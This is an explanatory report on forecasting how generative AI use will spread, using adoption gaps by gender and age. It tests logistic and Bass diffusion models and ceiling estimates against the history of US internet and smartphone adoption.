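# Using Gender, Age and Occupation Gaps to Forecast the Spread of Generative AI

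## Adoption gaps, diffusion curves and ceilings

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. Most surveys measure its use by asking about chatbots such as ChatGPT. Men, younger people and office workers took it up first. An adoption gap is the difference in use between two groups, such as men and women, at one time. Forecasters study these gaps to predict how fast use will grow and where it will stop, because it seems that the remaining growth must come from the groups that lag behind.

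The same gap can support two very different forecasts. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of Korean workers, 63.5% had used generative AI at some point, and use at work was highest among people in their 20s and 30s. Older workers may be a few years behind, in which case the national figure has a long way to rise, or many of them may never use it, in which case the figure is closer to its limit than it looks.

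### What counts as use

Ever-use is the share of a group who say they have ever used a technology. It counts somebody who tried a chatbot once in 2023 the same as somebody who works with one all day. Intensity is how often or how much users rely on the technology, for example the share who use it daily. A gap between groups can close in ever-use and remain in intensity. The sociologists DiMaggio and Hargittai urged researchers to look for this pattern in internet use. They wanted attention to shift from who has access to the inequality among people who already have it, in their equipment, their freedom to use it, their skills, the help available to them and their purposes for using it.

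Pace is how quickly the share of users rises, and the ceiling is the share of a population at which adoption levels off. The two are separate, since a technology can spread quickly to a low ceiling or slowly to a high one. The standard growth curves only rise, so they suit data on whether people have ever used a technology better than data on daily use, because people can stop using it. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of growth models, describes a version with an extra term for adopters who stop, but most forecasts leave that term out.

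### The logistic curve and the Bass model

Adoption over time usually traces a stretched S: slow, then fast, then slow again. The simplest formula with that shape is the logistic curve:

p(t) = L / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

Here p(t) is the share of the group using the technology at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate, and t0 is the midpoint, the date at which the share reaches half of L and rises fastest. The notation exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost exponential. At the midpoint, the share rises by Lk/4 a year. If k is 0.5 a year and the ceiling is 95%, the share at first grows by about 65% a year, doubling about every 17 months, and rises by just under 12 percentage points a year at the midpoint. It takes nearly nine years to go from one-tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths.

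A logistic curve needs some users to start with, because all its growth comes from existing ones. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, got round this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), where he tested his model on sales of eleven household products. He assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. In terms of shares, the model is:

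dp/dt = (a + b × p/L) × (L - p)

The term dp/dt is the speed at which the share is rising, and L - p is the share of people who will eventually adopt but have not yet done so. Each year a fraction of them adopt. Part of that fraction, a (the "coefficient of innovation"), is constant and represents people who adopt without prompting from other users. The rest grows with the share who already have the product, and b (the "coefficient of imitation") sets how strongly. Bass called these coefficients p and q, but this report uses p for the share. He also counted buyers instead of shares, so he used a market size m in place of L.

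Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, plot an example with a = 0.01 and b = 0.45. If time is measured in years, the future buyers who have not yet bought adopt at a rate of 1% a year at first and 23.5% a year once half have bought. Growth peaks after ln(b/a)/(a + b) years, a little over eight.

When a is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve, with b in the role of k. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted both to home solar panel installations and found that the innovation term was effectively zero and the two curves described the growth equally well. The examples that follow use the logistic because it is simpler.

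Neither formula includes a gap between groups. As Muller and Peres point out in *Innovation Diffusion*, the classic Bass model has no customer segments and treats the whole population as one pool of potential adopters. To account for a gap, a forecaster has to draw a separate curve for each group and then add the curves, weighted by group size.

### Three measures of one gap

Take two invented groups, A and B, and three surveys some years apart.

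| | Early survey | Middle survey | Late survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in group A | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Use in group B | 4% | 40% | 76% |
| Percentage-point gap (A minus B) | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Relative gap (A divided by B) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.18 |
| Log-odds gap | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

The percentage-point gap is one group's rate minus the other's. The relative gap is one rate divided by the other, and it means little unless the base is named. The same gap in the early survey can be reported as A's use being 150% higher than B's or B's being 60% lower than A's. The log-odds gap is the difference between the groups in ln(p/(1-p)), where p is a group's rate, ln is the natural logarithm and p/(1-p) is the number of users per non-user. Group A, at 90%, has nine users per non-user, and group B, at 76%, has a little over three.

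Between the early and middle surveys, the percentage-point gap more than triples while the relative gap shrinks, so a newspaper could accurately report that the gap is growing or that it is shrinking. Between the middle and late surveys, the percentage-point and relative gaps both narrow, but the log-odds gap widens because by then 24% of group B lack the technology, against 10% of the other group.

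Unlike the other gap measures, the log-odds gap stays constant, at k × D, if two groups follow the same logistic curve to 100% with one D years behind the other. A steadily widening log-odds gap therefore suggests that the groups differ in more than timing. This evidence is weak, though, because the gap shrinks towards zero at the end if both groups share a ceiling of 95%, and small surveys make it noisy at the beginning.

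The gap between groups can also be measured in time. *Application of an integral methodological approach to measuring the dynamics* (Dolničar, 2008), a study of the divide between people with and without digital technology, gives a hypothetical example. Adoption in the leading group rises from 10% in 2003 to 15% in 2004 and 20% in 2006, while adoption in the lagging group rises from 5% to 10% to 15%. The percentage-point gap stays the same and the relative gap narrows, but the lagging group falls from one year behind in 2004 to two years behind in 2006 because the leaders have slowed down.

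### Delay or lower ceiling

An adoption gap has two basic explanations. The lagging group may follow the same path later, or it may have a lower ceiling and level off at a smaller share. DiMaggio and Cohen argue in *Information Inequality and Network Externalities*, a comparison of television and the internet, that without a model of how the technology spreads, nobody can know whether an inequality is a lasting problem or a temporary nuisance.

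Pippa Norris, a political scientist at Harvard, named the two outcomes in *Digital Divide* (2001), a study of internet access and use in 179 nations. In her "normalisation" account, every group eventually reaches 100% adoption or close to it, and gaps widen only in the early years. In her "stratification" account, the lagging group starts later and levels off at a lower share.

Radio, television and the telephone reached nearly everybody in rich countries, and optimists expected falling prices to spread the internet just as widely. But Dolničar notes that digital equipment goes out of date and needs replacing, that it takes skill to use, and that some people understand a new technology and still don't want it. Dolničar doubts that these people should be called late adopters at all, because the label fits only people with at least some potential wish to use the technology.

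The two explanations are hard to tell apart. If both groups have a ceiling of 95% and a growth rate k of 0.5 a year, but one runs four years behind the other, the gap starts near zero and is widest halfway between the two midpoints, when the leaders stand at 69.5% and the followers at 25.5%. The widest gap is L × tanh(kD/4), where L is the ceiling, D is the delay in years and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that climbs from 0 towards 1. In this example it is 95 × tanh(0.5), or about 44 percentage points. Ten years after its widest point, the gap has shrunk to about 1.5 points.

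If the two groups keep the same timing but have ceilings of 95% and 51%, the gap grows to 44 points and stays there.

So a gap of 44 points is compatible with either full convergence or no convergence. The widest gap also depends on pace as well as delay. If k were 1 instead of 0.5, the same four-year delay would open a gap of 72 points, so a very wide gap may only mean that the technology is spreading fast.

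The early part of a lagging group's adoption curve can't show a forecaster whether the group is late or has a lower ceiling. Far below its midpoint t0, a logistic curve with ceiling L and growth rate k is close to L × exp(k(t - t0)). A delay of D years multiplies this by exp(-kD), which is 0.135 when k = 0.5 and D = 4. Cutting the ceiling to 13.5% of its old value multiplies it by the same factor. A group that is four years late on its way to 95% therefore starts out like a group that is on time and heading for a ceiling of about 13%.

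Any combination of ceiling and delay for which L × exp(-kD) is about 13% also produces the same early adoption. One example is a ceiling of 51% with a delay of 2.8 years, which is stratification as Norris described it. The table shows all three versions of the lagging group, with the leaders' midpoint in year 8.

| Year | Leading group | Lagging group: 4 years late, ceiling 95% | Lagging group: on time, ceiling 13% | Lagging group: 2.8 years late, ceiling 51% |
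|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 11.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 25.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| 8 | 47.5% | 11.3% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| 10 | 69.5% | 25.5% | 9.4% | 20.7% |
| 14 | 90.5% | 69.5% | 12.2% | 42.6% |
| 20 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 12.8% | 50.5% |

In year 4 the three versions differ by at most 0.2 points. A survey of 1,000 people from the lagging group could not separate them, because its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) would be about 0.4 points. By year 8 the 13% ceiling is plainly wrong, but the 51% ceiling is still plausible. It is one point below the pure delay, a gap equal to the standard error of a 1,000-person survey at that level. By then half of the leading group's eventual users have adopted the technology.

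Repeated surveys help, and so does knowing why a group lags. DiMaggio and Cohen list reasons to check. A one-off price tends to fall as production grows, while a monthly fee continues to burden poorer households. A technology that requires skill favours the educated and the young. One that is useful mainly for reaching other users spreads within social circles, so gaps last longer between groups that seldom mix.

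Their television case also shows that a ceiling can move. In 1950 only a little over half of Americans lived within range of a broadcast station, which capped the share who could usefully own a set. By 1954, 95% lived within range. Most people who were out of range in 1950 therefore faced a delay of a few years rather than a permanently lower ceiling.

### What closing a gap adds

If the lagging group catches up, the total share of users rises by that group's share of the population times the percentage-point gap. If the two groups in the example are the same size, total use is 47.5% when the gap is widest, and closing the 44-point gap adds 22 points. If the lagging group is a fifth of the population, closing the same gap adds about 9 points.

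This limits how much a gap can matter. A 10-point gap between two halves of a population accounts for 5 points of total use, whichever explanation is true, and surveys with different wording can disagree by that much. Most of the growth in such a case has to come from both groups rising together, which the gap does not affect. In the example, the other 25.5 points between 47.5% and the ceiling of 95% come from the leaders' continued rise, with the followers keeping up.

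The formula also assumes that group membership is fixed, which is reasonable for men and women but not for age brackets, because people move through them. A rise in use among the over-65s may be cohort replacement, in which people who already used the technology age into the group without anyone changing their habits.

### Ceilings fitted before the curve bends

Early adoption data contain little information about the ceiling, although curve-fitting software will always return an estimate of it. In a logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is k × (1 - p/L), where p is the share of the group who are users and L is the ceiling. The ceiling affects growth only through p/L, which is tiny at first. When 5% of a group are users and k is 0.5, a ceiling of 95% gives a growth rate of 0.474 a year and a ceiling of 51% gives 0.451. A survey whose standard error is a seventh of the share cannot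 detect that difference.

The best-known study of the problem is Van den Bulte and Lilien's *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997). They had noticed that ceilings estimated with the Bass model were often suspiciously close to the last observed number of adopters. They refitted the model for twelve innovations as later observations came in. On average, each 10% rise in the number of adopters so far raised the estimated ceiling by about 5% and lowered the estimated strength of imitation by about 10%.

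To test whether the bias arose only because the Bass model was wrong for those products, Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data from a Bass curve they had chosen themselves, and the bias was still there. In conditions typical of marketing work, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and imitation 30% too strong, so the forecast would show fast growth that stops too soon. They traced the bias to having too little data for the number of unknowns in the model. When they added more parameters to fix it, on six innovations, the estimates drifted more. Forecasters can't correct the bias by raising every ceiling by a fixed percentage, because Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the drift can run in the opposite direction, depending on how skewed the adoption curve is.

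In Van den Bulte and Lilien's simulations, the bias in the estimated ceiling depended partly on how far the last observation fell short of the true ceiling, and a lagging group by definition falls further short. Fitting a separate curve to each group will therefore tend to give the lagging group a lower ceiling even when the true ceilings are equal, which makes a pure delay look like stratification. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) observe in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early estimates of an S-curve's ceiling tend towards twice the current level. In year 8 of the example, with the leaders at 47.5% and the followers at 11.3%, the fitted ceilings would be 95% and about 23%, although the true ceiling is 95% for both groups.

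Recent forecasts of home solar adoption have run into this problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) used a Bass model to predict new adopters in quarters left out of the fitting, and the predictions were off by 47% on average. A model of individual households' decisions was off by about 16%. The paper's explanation is that adoption was at too early a stage to show the S-curve. The other solar study, *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, estimated a ceiling of 118,600 installations when 112,086 were already in place. That ceiling is only 6% above the existing total, and Van den Bulte and Lilien were suspicious of estimates that close. But the fitted curve had passed its midpoint 16 months earlier, so this estimate is better supported than most.

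The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that some researchers trust estimates of the ceiling once adoption reaches the curve's midpoint. It adds that a fitted S-curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Others hope for better algorithms. Langrené and colleagues cite work in which a genetic algorithm (a search method that combines and mutates candidate solutions), used with ordinary curve-fitting, gave unbiased estimates from sales data that stopped before the peak. That is encouraging if the product follows a Bass curve.

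Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves that are identical until they reach half the lower ceiling and then diverge, so no algorithm can tell them apart from early data, however clean. They also simulate an epidemic in a population split into groups of 10% and 90% with different immunity. Two quite different versions of the outbreak match for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Adoption is a close parallel, since early users come mostly from the eager groups and their behaviour may reveal little about everyone else. Data broken down by group at least let a forecaster observe some of the slower population directly, which a national total doesn't.

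They advise treating a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth meets resistance almost from the start. The upper bound for a survey share is 100%, which still leaves a wide range, from 23% to 100%.

The other remedy is to use knowledge from outside the data. Maier and Scherer, who forecast electric-car ownership in Germany for insurers, say that every standard way of fitting the Bass model is unreliable early on. They instead start with a prior, a range of plausible values for pace and ceiling based on similar products and expert judgment, and revise it as sales figures arrive. While there are few data, such a forecast is about as good as the choice of similar products. One way to check that choice is to back-test it, by making a forecast from only the data available at an earlier date and comparing it with what happened. This is possible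 for older technologies because their growth has already slowed.

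## Internet use in the United States since 1995

Internet use is well suited to a back-test because its spread through the United States is nearly complete and the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has surveyed American adults about it almost every year since 2000. The early users were mostly young and more often male than female, much like the early users of chatbots. By 2000, when only half the country was online, the gap between men and women had shrunk to four percentage points. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults was 56 points that year and did not fall below ten until 2023.

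Pew Research Center counts people who currently use the internet, so its figures are lower than the share who have ever used it. In spring 2002, 58% of adults were online and 42% were not. Pew's *The Ever-Shifting Internet Population* (2003) found that 17% of these non-users had once been online, and that most of them had stopped because of a broken computer or trouble with their provider. About 65% of adults had therefore used the internet at some point.

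### Men and women

The figures for 1995 are rough. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Internet Access* cites a survey from that year in which 9% of men and 4% of women had used a modem to reach a bulletin board or an information service such as CompuServe. Poynter (2013), a journalism institute, quotes a Pew figure of 14% of Americans online in 1995. *How Women and Men Use the Internet* (Fallows, 2005) gives about 20%, with men making up 58% of users.

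Suppose a forecaster knew only that 9% of men and 4% of women were online. If the forecaster treated the gap as a delay and held the log-odds gap fixed at 0.86, the forecast would be 33% of women online when 54% of men were. If the forecaster treated it as a lower ceiling for women and held the ratio fixed, the forecast would be 24%. Men reached 54% in 2000, when 50% of women were online. The delay forecast is still too low with the milder 1995 figures. If 20% of adults were online and 58% of them were men, about 24% of men and 16% of women were users, and a fixed log-odds gap gives 42% of women in 2000. Women caught up faster than either method predicted, many of them at the end of the decade. According to Pew Research Center (2000), more than nine million women went online for the first time in a single six-month period.

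Ono and Zavodny (2003), in *Gender and the Internet*, used several surveys from 1997 to 2001 to trace trends in internet use and estimate whether a gender gap remained after controlling for socioeconomic characteristics. In the mid-1990s, women were significantly less likely than men to be online. That difference had disappeared by 2000, but women who were online still used the internet less often and less intensively than men did.

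Pew's raw percentages show the gender gap closing later. In March 2000, 49% of men and 44% of women were online, a difference Fallows describes as significant. Pew called men and women equal in 2005, when 68% of men and 66% of women were online, but a later Pew analysis dated parity to 2008, at 74% and 73%. Pew's dates may be later partly because it did not adjust for age or income. Among people over 65 in 2005, 34% of men and 21% of women were online, while among people under 30 the figures were 80% of men and 86% of women. Because there are also more old women than old men, a small overall gap could remain even after women under 65 had caught up.

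From 2001 to 2008, the share of women online each year was within two percentage points of the share of men online the year before, so women were about a year behind. When internet use grows by around three points a year, a one-year delay produces a gap of about three points, and the gap disappears when growth slows.

The narrowing gender gap had little to do with how far the internet would spread. Total use rose from 52% in 2000 to 84% in 2015, while the gap shrank from four points to one. Because women are about half of the population, the narrower gap accounted for only about 1.5 points of that 32-point rise. Men and women were already near parity in 2000, when nearly half the country was still offline. A forecaster who took the closing gap as a sign that growth was ending would have set the final level 40 points too low.

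The gender gap in intensity of use lasted longer. In 2005, Fallows found that 44% of men who used the internet went online several times a day, against 39% of women, and that 61% of these men were online on a typical day, against 57% of the women. Among those online on a typical day, half of the men and 45% of the women spent more than an hour online. Age accounted for much of the gap. Among users under 30, 40% of men and 38% of women went online several times a day, a difference too small to be conclusive, while among users over 65 the shares were 31% and 21%. The share was 24% for both teenage boys and teenage girls. In Fallows's regressions on some of the surveys, age and connection speed predicted daily use and sex did not, but she warned that the results were inconsistent and the analysis not comprehensive.

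Based on these patterns, Fallows expected women to close the intensity gap as more of them got broadband and as the oldest women, who used the internet least, left the online population. She also thought the share of women online might overtake the share of men once the younger women of 2005 had aged. By 2013 the shares were equal, at 84%, but in 2015 men were ahead, at 85% to 84%.

### The gap that stayed open worldwide

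The gender gap in internet use is wider worldwide than it was in the United States at the same overall level of use. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 79% of men and 74% of women now use the internet, or 76% overall (ITU, 2026). When 76% of American adults used the internet, in 2009 and 2010, the gap between men and women was one or two points.

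For years, growth in internet use did little to close the global gender gap. ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025) reported that 77% of men and 71% of women used the internet, so women's rate was 0.92 of men's. The ratio was the same in 2019, although the number of users of each sex grew by nearly 45% between the two years. The 2026 ratio is 0.94, which may be a real improvement, but part of the change could be revision, because ITU updates its past estimates with every edition (it raised the 2025 total from 6.0 to 6.1 billion people).

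Regional trends explain why the average has changed so little. Europe, the Americas and the CIS countries (Russia and several of its neighbours) have reached gender parity, which ITU defines as a ratio between 0.98 and 1.02. Between 2019 and 2025, Africa rose from 0.70 to 0.78, the Arab States stayed at 0.86, and Asia-Pacific slipped from 0.92 to 0.91. Parity usually comes with economic development, but small island developing states have it with fewer than two-thirds of their people online, so the overall level of use doesn't determine the gap between the sexes.

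Ono and Zavodny, in *Gender Differences in Information Technology Usage*, compared the United States with Japan and attributed much of Japan's gender gap in computer and internet use and skills to the large share of working women in nonstandard jobs, such as part-time and temporary ones. Anyone forecasting that Japanese women would follow American women a few years later would also have had to assume that those jobs would change.

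The gap between men and women again matters little for the future size of the online population. Raising women's rate of internet use to men's would add about 2.5 percentage points to the worldwide rate of 76%. The gap between high-income countries, at 93%, and low-income countries, at 32%, leaves far more room for growth.

### Young and old

Pew Research Center's *Internet use by age* covers nearly every year from 2000 to 2026. The table shows six of those years, with two measures of the gap between the youngest and oldest adults.

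| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Percentage-point gap, youngest minus oldest | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70% | 61% | 46% | 14% | 56 | 2.7 |
| 2005 | 83% | 79% | 66% | 28% | 55 | 2.5 |
| 2010 | 92% | 85% | 74% | 43% | 49 | 2.7 |
| 2015 | 97% | 95% | 82% | 63% | 34 | 2.9 |
| 2021 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 75% | 24 | 3.5 |
| 2026 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 89% | 10 | 2.5 |

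Internet use among over-65s doubled between 2000 and 2005, but the percentage-point gap between them and young adults barely changed, so that gap alone would not have shown the growth. A simple delay would keep the log-odds gap steady. In Pew's yearly figures it was only roughly steady, ranging from 2.4 to 3.2 between 2000 and 2015. Its rise to 3.5 in 2021 is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the measure is very sensitive when use among young adults is around 99%. If their true share that year was 98.5%, the gap was only 3.1.

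Internet use among Americans over 65 reached 46% in 2011, the level among people aged 50 to 64 in 2000. In 2019 it passed 70%, the level among the youngest group in 2000. A forecaster in 2000 could not have known that older people would reach that level, or that it would take them nineteen years.

Pew Research Center has given three different figures for the share of Americans over 65 who were online in 2015. Its June analysis put the share at 58%. In July, AFP's *Still offline* (2015) reported from a new Pew analysis that 39% were offline, which makes 61% online. Pew's current series gives 63%. The most likely explanation is that Pew added surveys as the year went on. The June figure was based on two surveys of 3,004 people in total, as AFP's *US Internet adoption steady as 'digital gaps' persist* (2015) noted. The July figure was based on three surveys of 5,005 people, and the current series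 pools all the surveys from each year.

The other problem is that Pew changed its polling method. It polled by phone through 2021, switched to web and mail in 2023, and has used web, mail and phone since 2024. The share of over-65s using the internet rose from 75% in 2021 to 88% in 2023, the largest jump in the series, and the new method may explain some of that jump. The long-term rise was real, though, since the phone polls alone show an increase from 14% in 2000 to 75% in 2021.

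### Ageing into the figures

Most people over 65 in 2015 had been 50 to 64 in 2000, when that age group was already online at more than three times the rate of people over 65. How much of the rise in internet use among people over 65 came from this cohort replacement, and how much from older people taking up the internet late?

By a rough calculation, ageing alone explains about half of the rise in internet use among Americans over 65 between 2000 and 2015. In 2000, 14% of people aged 65 and over were online, as were 46% of those aged 50 to 64. By 2015, the older group was 80 or over and made up about a quarter of over-65s, and the younger group was 65 to 79. If nobody had changed their habits after 2000, about 38% of over-65s would have been online in 2015. The actual share was 58% to 63%, depending on the Pew figure used, so ageing accounts for about 24 points of a rise of 44 to 49 points.

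The other half came from late adopters. Pew Research Center's *Offline Adults* reported that 62% of people born in 1936 or earlier were offline in 2013, so 38% were online. These people were 64 or older in 2000, which makes them almost exactly the group that was 14% online that year. Deaths could have raised the share a little, because internet users were generally better off and younger than non-users. But deaths alone would have raised it to 38% only if more than 60% of the group had died, all of them non-users. Most of the rise must have come from people who first went online in their late sixties, seventies and eighties.

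Internet use also rose among Americans who were 50 to 64 in 2000, from 46% that year to an estimated 65–71% in 2015. This estimate assumes that 38% of people over 80 used the internet in 2015.

The pattern continued after 2015. In 2026, 89% of people over 65 are online, but in 2015 none of them belonged to an age group that was more than 82% online. The rise cannot be due only to internet users growing older, although the change in polling method makes the comparison less reliable.

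A forecaster in 2000 could have calculated the 38% for 2015 from cohort replacement with little more than arithmetic, and it would have been a safe minimum. Late adoption accounted for the rest of the growth, and a forecaster could not have estimated its size from the 2000 age figures. The same cohort calculation for 2026, using rough age shares, gives a little over 50%.

### A forecast made in 2005

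By 2005 a forecaster had six years of data on internet use among over-65s, which had risen from 14% to 28%. The usual method is to convert both shares to log-odds and extend a straight line through them, which assumes a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The cruder method is to assume that the share keeps rising by 2.8 percentage points a year.

| Year | Log-odds line | Line in percentage points | Pew's current series |
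|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 48% | 42% | 43% |
| 2015 | 69% | 56% | 63% |
| 2021 | 86% | 73% | 75% |
| 2026 | 94% | 87% | 89% |

The logistic forecast of internet use among over-65s was too high throughout. It predicted 69% for 2015, but Pew reported 58% that June, and use reached 69% only between 2018 and 2019, three or four years late. That is not bad for a forecast over so many years, but the error matters to anyone who needs the date. The forecast was also sensitive to its starting year. Pew reported 14% for both 2000 and 2001, and drawing the line from 2001 to 2005, instead of starting in 2000, raises the 2015 forecast from 69% to 77%.

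The crude line did better than the logistic forecast in most years, though I doubt many forecasters would have chosen it. It was within two points in 2010, 2021 and 2026. For 2015, it missed Pew's June figure by two points and the current one by seven, while the logistic forecast missed them by eleven and six, so which was closer depends on which Pew figure is used. The crude line can't continue for long, since it would pass 100% in about 2031. A plausible reason for its success is that people enter an age group at a fairly even rate, with a similar number of 64-year-olds turning 65 every year. A logistic curve, where existing users draw in new ones, has no such steady intake.

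### The flat years

American internet use seemed to stop growing between 2012 and 2015. Pew Research Center put the share of adults online at 83% in 2012 and 84% in each of the next three years. Pew noted that the share offline had barely changed "despite recent government and social service programs", and AFP concluded that the remaining non-users might be difficult to reach. A curve fitted to those totals would have levelled off at about 85%.

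The share of people offline fell from 16% in 2015 to about 4% in 2026. Weighting Pew's figures for each age group by the group's approximate size gives total internet use of about 93% in 2021, the last year of phone-only polling, about 95% in 2023 and about 96% in 2026.

Growth in internet use paused three times between 2001 and 2010, and resumed each time. After years of steady growth, use hovered between 57% and 61% from October 2001. The 2003 Pew report considered three explanations: people dropping offline might be offsetting newcomers, the weak economy might be holding families back, or adoption might have peaked. Use reached 68% by 2005. It stalled again at 74% in 2007 and 2008 and at 76% in 2009 and 2010, then rose seven points in two years. A forecast that treated any of these pauses as the ceiling would have been too low by at least ten points.

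Data by age gave some indication that growth had not ended with the last pause. From 2012 to 2015, even on the June figures, internet use rose from 54% to 58% among people over 65 and from 79% to 81% among those aged 50 to 64, while it stayed at 96% among the youngest adults. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the rise came from internet users moving into an older age group, which raises that group's average without changing the national total.

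The share of American adults online can rise even if nobody starts or stops using the internet. About 1% of adults die each year. If about half of them are offline and nearly everyone turning 18 is online, the share rises by around half a point a year, or about 1.5 points over three years. That is within the margin of error of 1.6 to 2 points that AFP reported for Pew's 2015 surveys, so three years of flat results were consistent with slow growth.

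A simple logistic forecast for the whole population overestimates internet use, whereas assuming a plateau underestimates it. A log-odds line through 52% in 2000 and 68% in 2005 gives 89% in 2015, five points above Pew's total for that year, so the forecast would have looked like a failure at the time. The same line gives 97% in 2026, which is about a point too high.

### What non-users said about going online

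Surveys also asked people who were offline whether they would ever join. In principle their answers are a better guide to the ceiling on adoption than any curve, because they are the ones who will decide. *Who's Not Online* (Lenhart 2000) used a special survey from April 2000 that included 1,158 adults without internet access. Of these, 57% said they would not get it (32% definitely, 25% probably), while 12% said they definitely would and 29% said they probably would. Two years later, 56% of non-users said they would probably or definitely never go online.

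Later surveys asked non-users whether they wanted to start using the internet rather than whether they expected to. In 2010, according to Heimlich's *Don’t Use the Internet*, one in ten non-users wanted to start, and nearly half gave lack of time or interest as their reason for staying offline. Pew Research Center (2013) found that 8% of non-users would like to start and 92% were not interested.

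Taking the answers at face value gives a ceiling for each survey: everyone already online, plus the non-users who expected or wanted to join.

| Survey | Share of adults offline | Non-users' answer | Implied ceiling | Pew's total passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 50% | 57% would not get access | 72% | 2007 |
| 2002 | 42% | 56% would never go online | 76% | 2011 |
| 2010 | 24% | one in ten wanted to start | 78% | 2011 |
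| 2013 | 15% | 8% wanted to start | 86% | by 2018, on the age rows |

Every one of these forecasts was too low, and the one based on the 2010 survey failed within a year or so. The comparison is a little unfair to the last two surveys, since people who don't want to use the internet may still expect to end up using it. In 2002, Pew Research Center found that only 14% of non-users wanted to go online, but 40% thought they probably or definitely would. Even counting only the 32% who said "definitely not" in the 2000 survey gives a ceiling of 84%. Internet use stood at that level from 2013 to 2015, so the forecast would have looked accurate for three years.

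The answers were no better at predicting gaps between groups. In 2002, 46% of offline men and 35% of offline women thought they would go online some day. If all of them had, 79% of men and 72% of women would have been online, widening the gap from four points to seven, but the gap closed. Among non-users, 62% of whites and 39% of blacks said they would "never" go online, which suggested that internet use could eventually reach a larger share of black Americans than of white Americans. But in 2015, 85% of whites and 78% of blacks were online.

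But offline Americans predicted their own behaviour fairly well. In 2000, 74% of those over 50 did not plan to get access. If the same share applied to the over-65s, 86% of whom were offline, about 36% of that generation would eventually have been online. In 2013, 38% were. The match is partly luck, since the 74% covers everyone offline over 50 and deaths had reduced the group by 2013. Still, it suggests that the survey-based ceilings went wrong by assuming the population of 2000 would not change, when the refusers were mostly old and the people replacing them were nearly all online.

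In 2013 this way of forecasting would have been badly wrong for older Americans. That year 44% of over-65s were offline and only 5% of those wanted to start, which implies a ceiling of 58% online. The share was 58% in June 2015, according to Pew, and 89% eleven years later. Of the offline over-65s in 2013, 66% said they would need help to go online and 13% said they would know enough to manage. Many may have stayed offline because the internet seemed too hard, which can change more easily than a settled dislike. Usability was the main obstacle for about a third of non-users in 2013, up from about one in five in 2010, according to Poynter.

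### The forecast that held up

Lenhart made the best forecast of the ceiling in September 2000, in the same report that gave the 57% figure. She took the refusals as a sign that growth would slow, and it did, from six percentage points or more of adults a year between 1995 and 2000 to about three a year between 2000 and 2005. But she expected the internet to reach the levels of the telephone, at 94% of Americans, and television, at 98%, "perhaps in a generation". Her reasons were that the holdouts were older people and that most offline people under 30 planned to get access. Lee Rainie, who directed the Pew project, gave CBS News the same time scale.

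Pew's figures by age group imply that total internet use was about 95% in 2023, 23 years after Lenhart's forecast. She based the forecast on the ages of the people who said no and a comparison with two older household technologies, without fitting a curve. Its date was vague enough that the forecast was hard to get wrong. It would have been little use for planning because it gave no figures for 2010 or 2015.

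Tara McPherson, a University of Southern California professor who studied access to technology, was more cautious in the CBS story. She thought universal access might never be achievable and pointed out that a small number of Americans still had no telephone. In 2026, 11% of Americans over 65 were offline.

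## Smartphones since 2011

Smartphones replaced a device most people already carried, whereas going online in 2000 usually meant buying a computer and learning to use it. In May 2011, when Pew first measured smartphone ownership, 83% of American adults had a mobile phone of some kind and 35% had a smartphone. Young adults were far more likely than older ones to own a smartphone, as they had been to use the internet, and men were somewhat more likely to own one than women. By 2026, smartphone ownership had reached 91%.

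Smith (2011), in *35% of American adults own a smartphone*, counted people as owners if they called their phone a smartphone or said it ran on a smartphone system such as Android. He needed both questions because 14% of mobile phone owners did not know whether their phone was a smartphone. The table adds later Pew Research Center figures, mainly from *The Smartphone Difference* (2015), Pew's analysis of its 2021 survey and *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026). The 2012 row combines February survey figures with September figures for young adults, both reported in Rainie's *Smartphone Ownership Update* (2012). The 2012 figures for men and women come from Digital Commerce 360.

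| Survey | Men | Women | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Age gap, points | Age gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 39% | 31% | 52% | 45% | 24% | 11% | 41 | 2.2 |
| 2012 | 49% | 44% | 66% | – | – | 13% | 53 | 2.6 |
| January 2014 | – | – | 83% | 74% | 49% | 19% | 64 | 3.0 |
| December 2014 | 66% | 63% | 85% | 79% | 54% | 27% | 58 | 2.7 |
| February 2021 | – | – | 96% | 95% | 83% | 61% | 35 | 2.7 |
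| 2026 | 92% | 91% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 79% | 18 | 2.2 |

The widest age gap, 64 points, is the least well supported because the 83% figure for young adults comes only from *Who has smartphones*, a summary of Pew's survey by the retail-data company Storesight.

The gender gap closed quickly. Women passed men's 2011 rate of 39% within nine months. A forecaster who assumed the gap meant a lower ceiling for women, and kept the ratio of women's rate to men's at its 2011 level, would have put women at 73% in 2026. Keeping the log-odds gap fixed instead gives 89%, close to the actual 91%.

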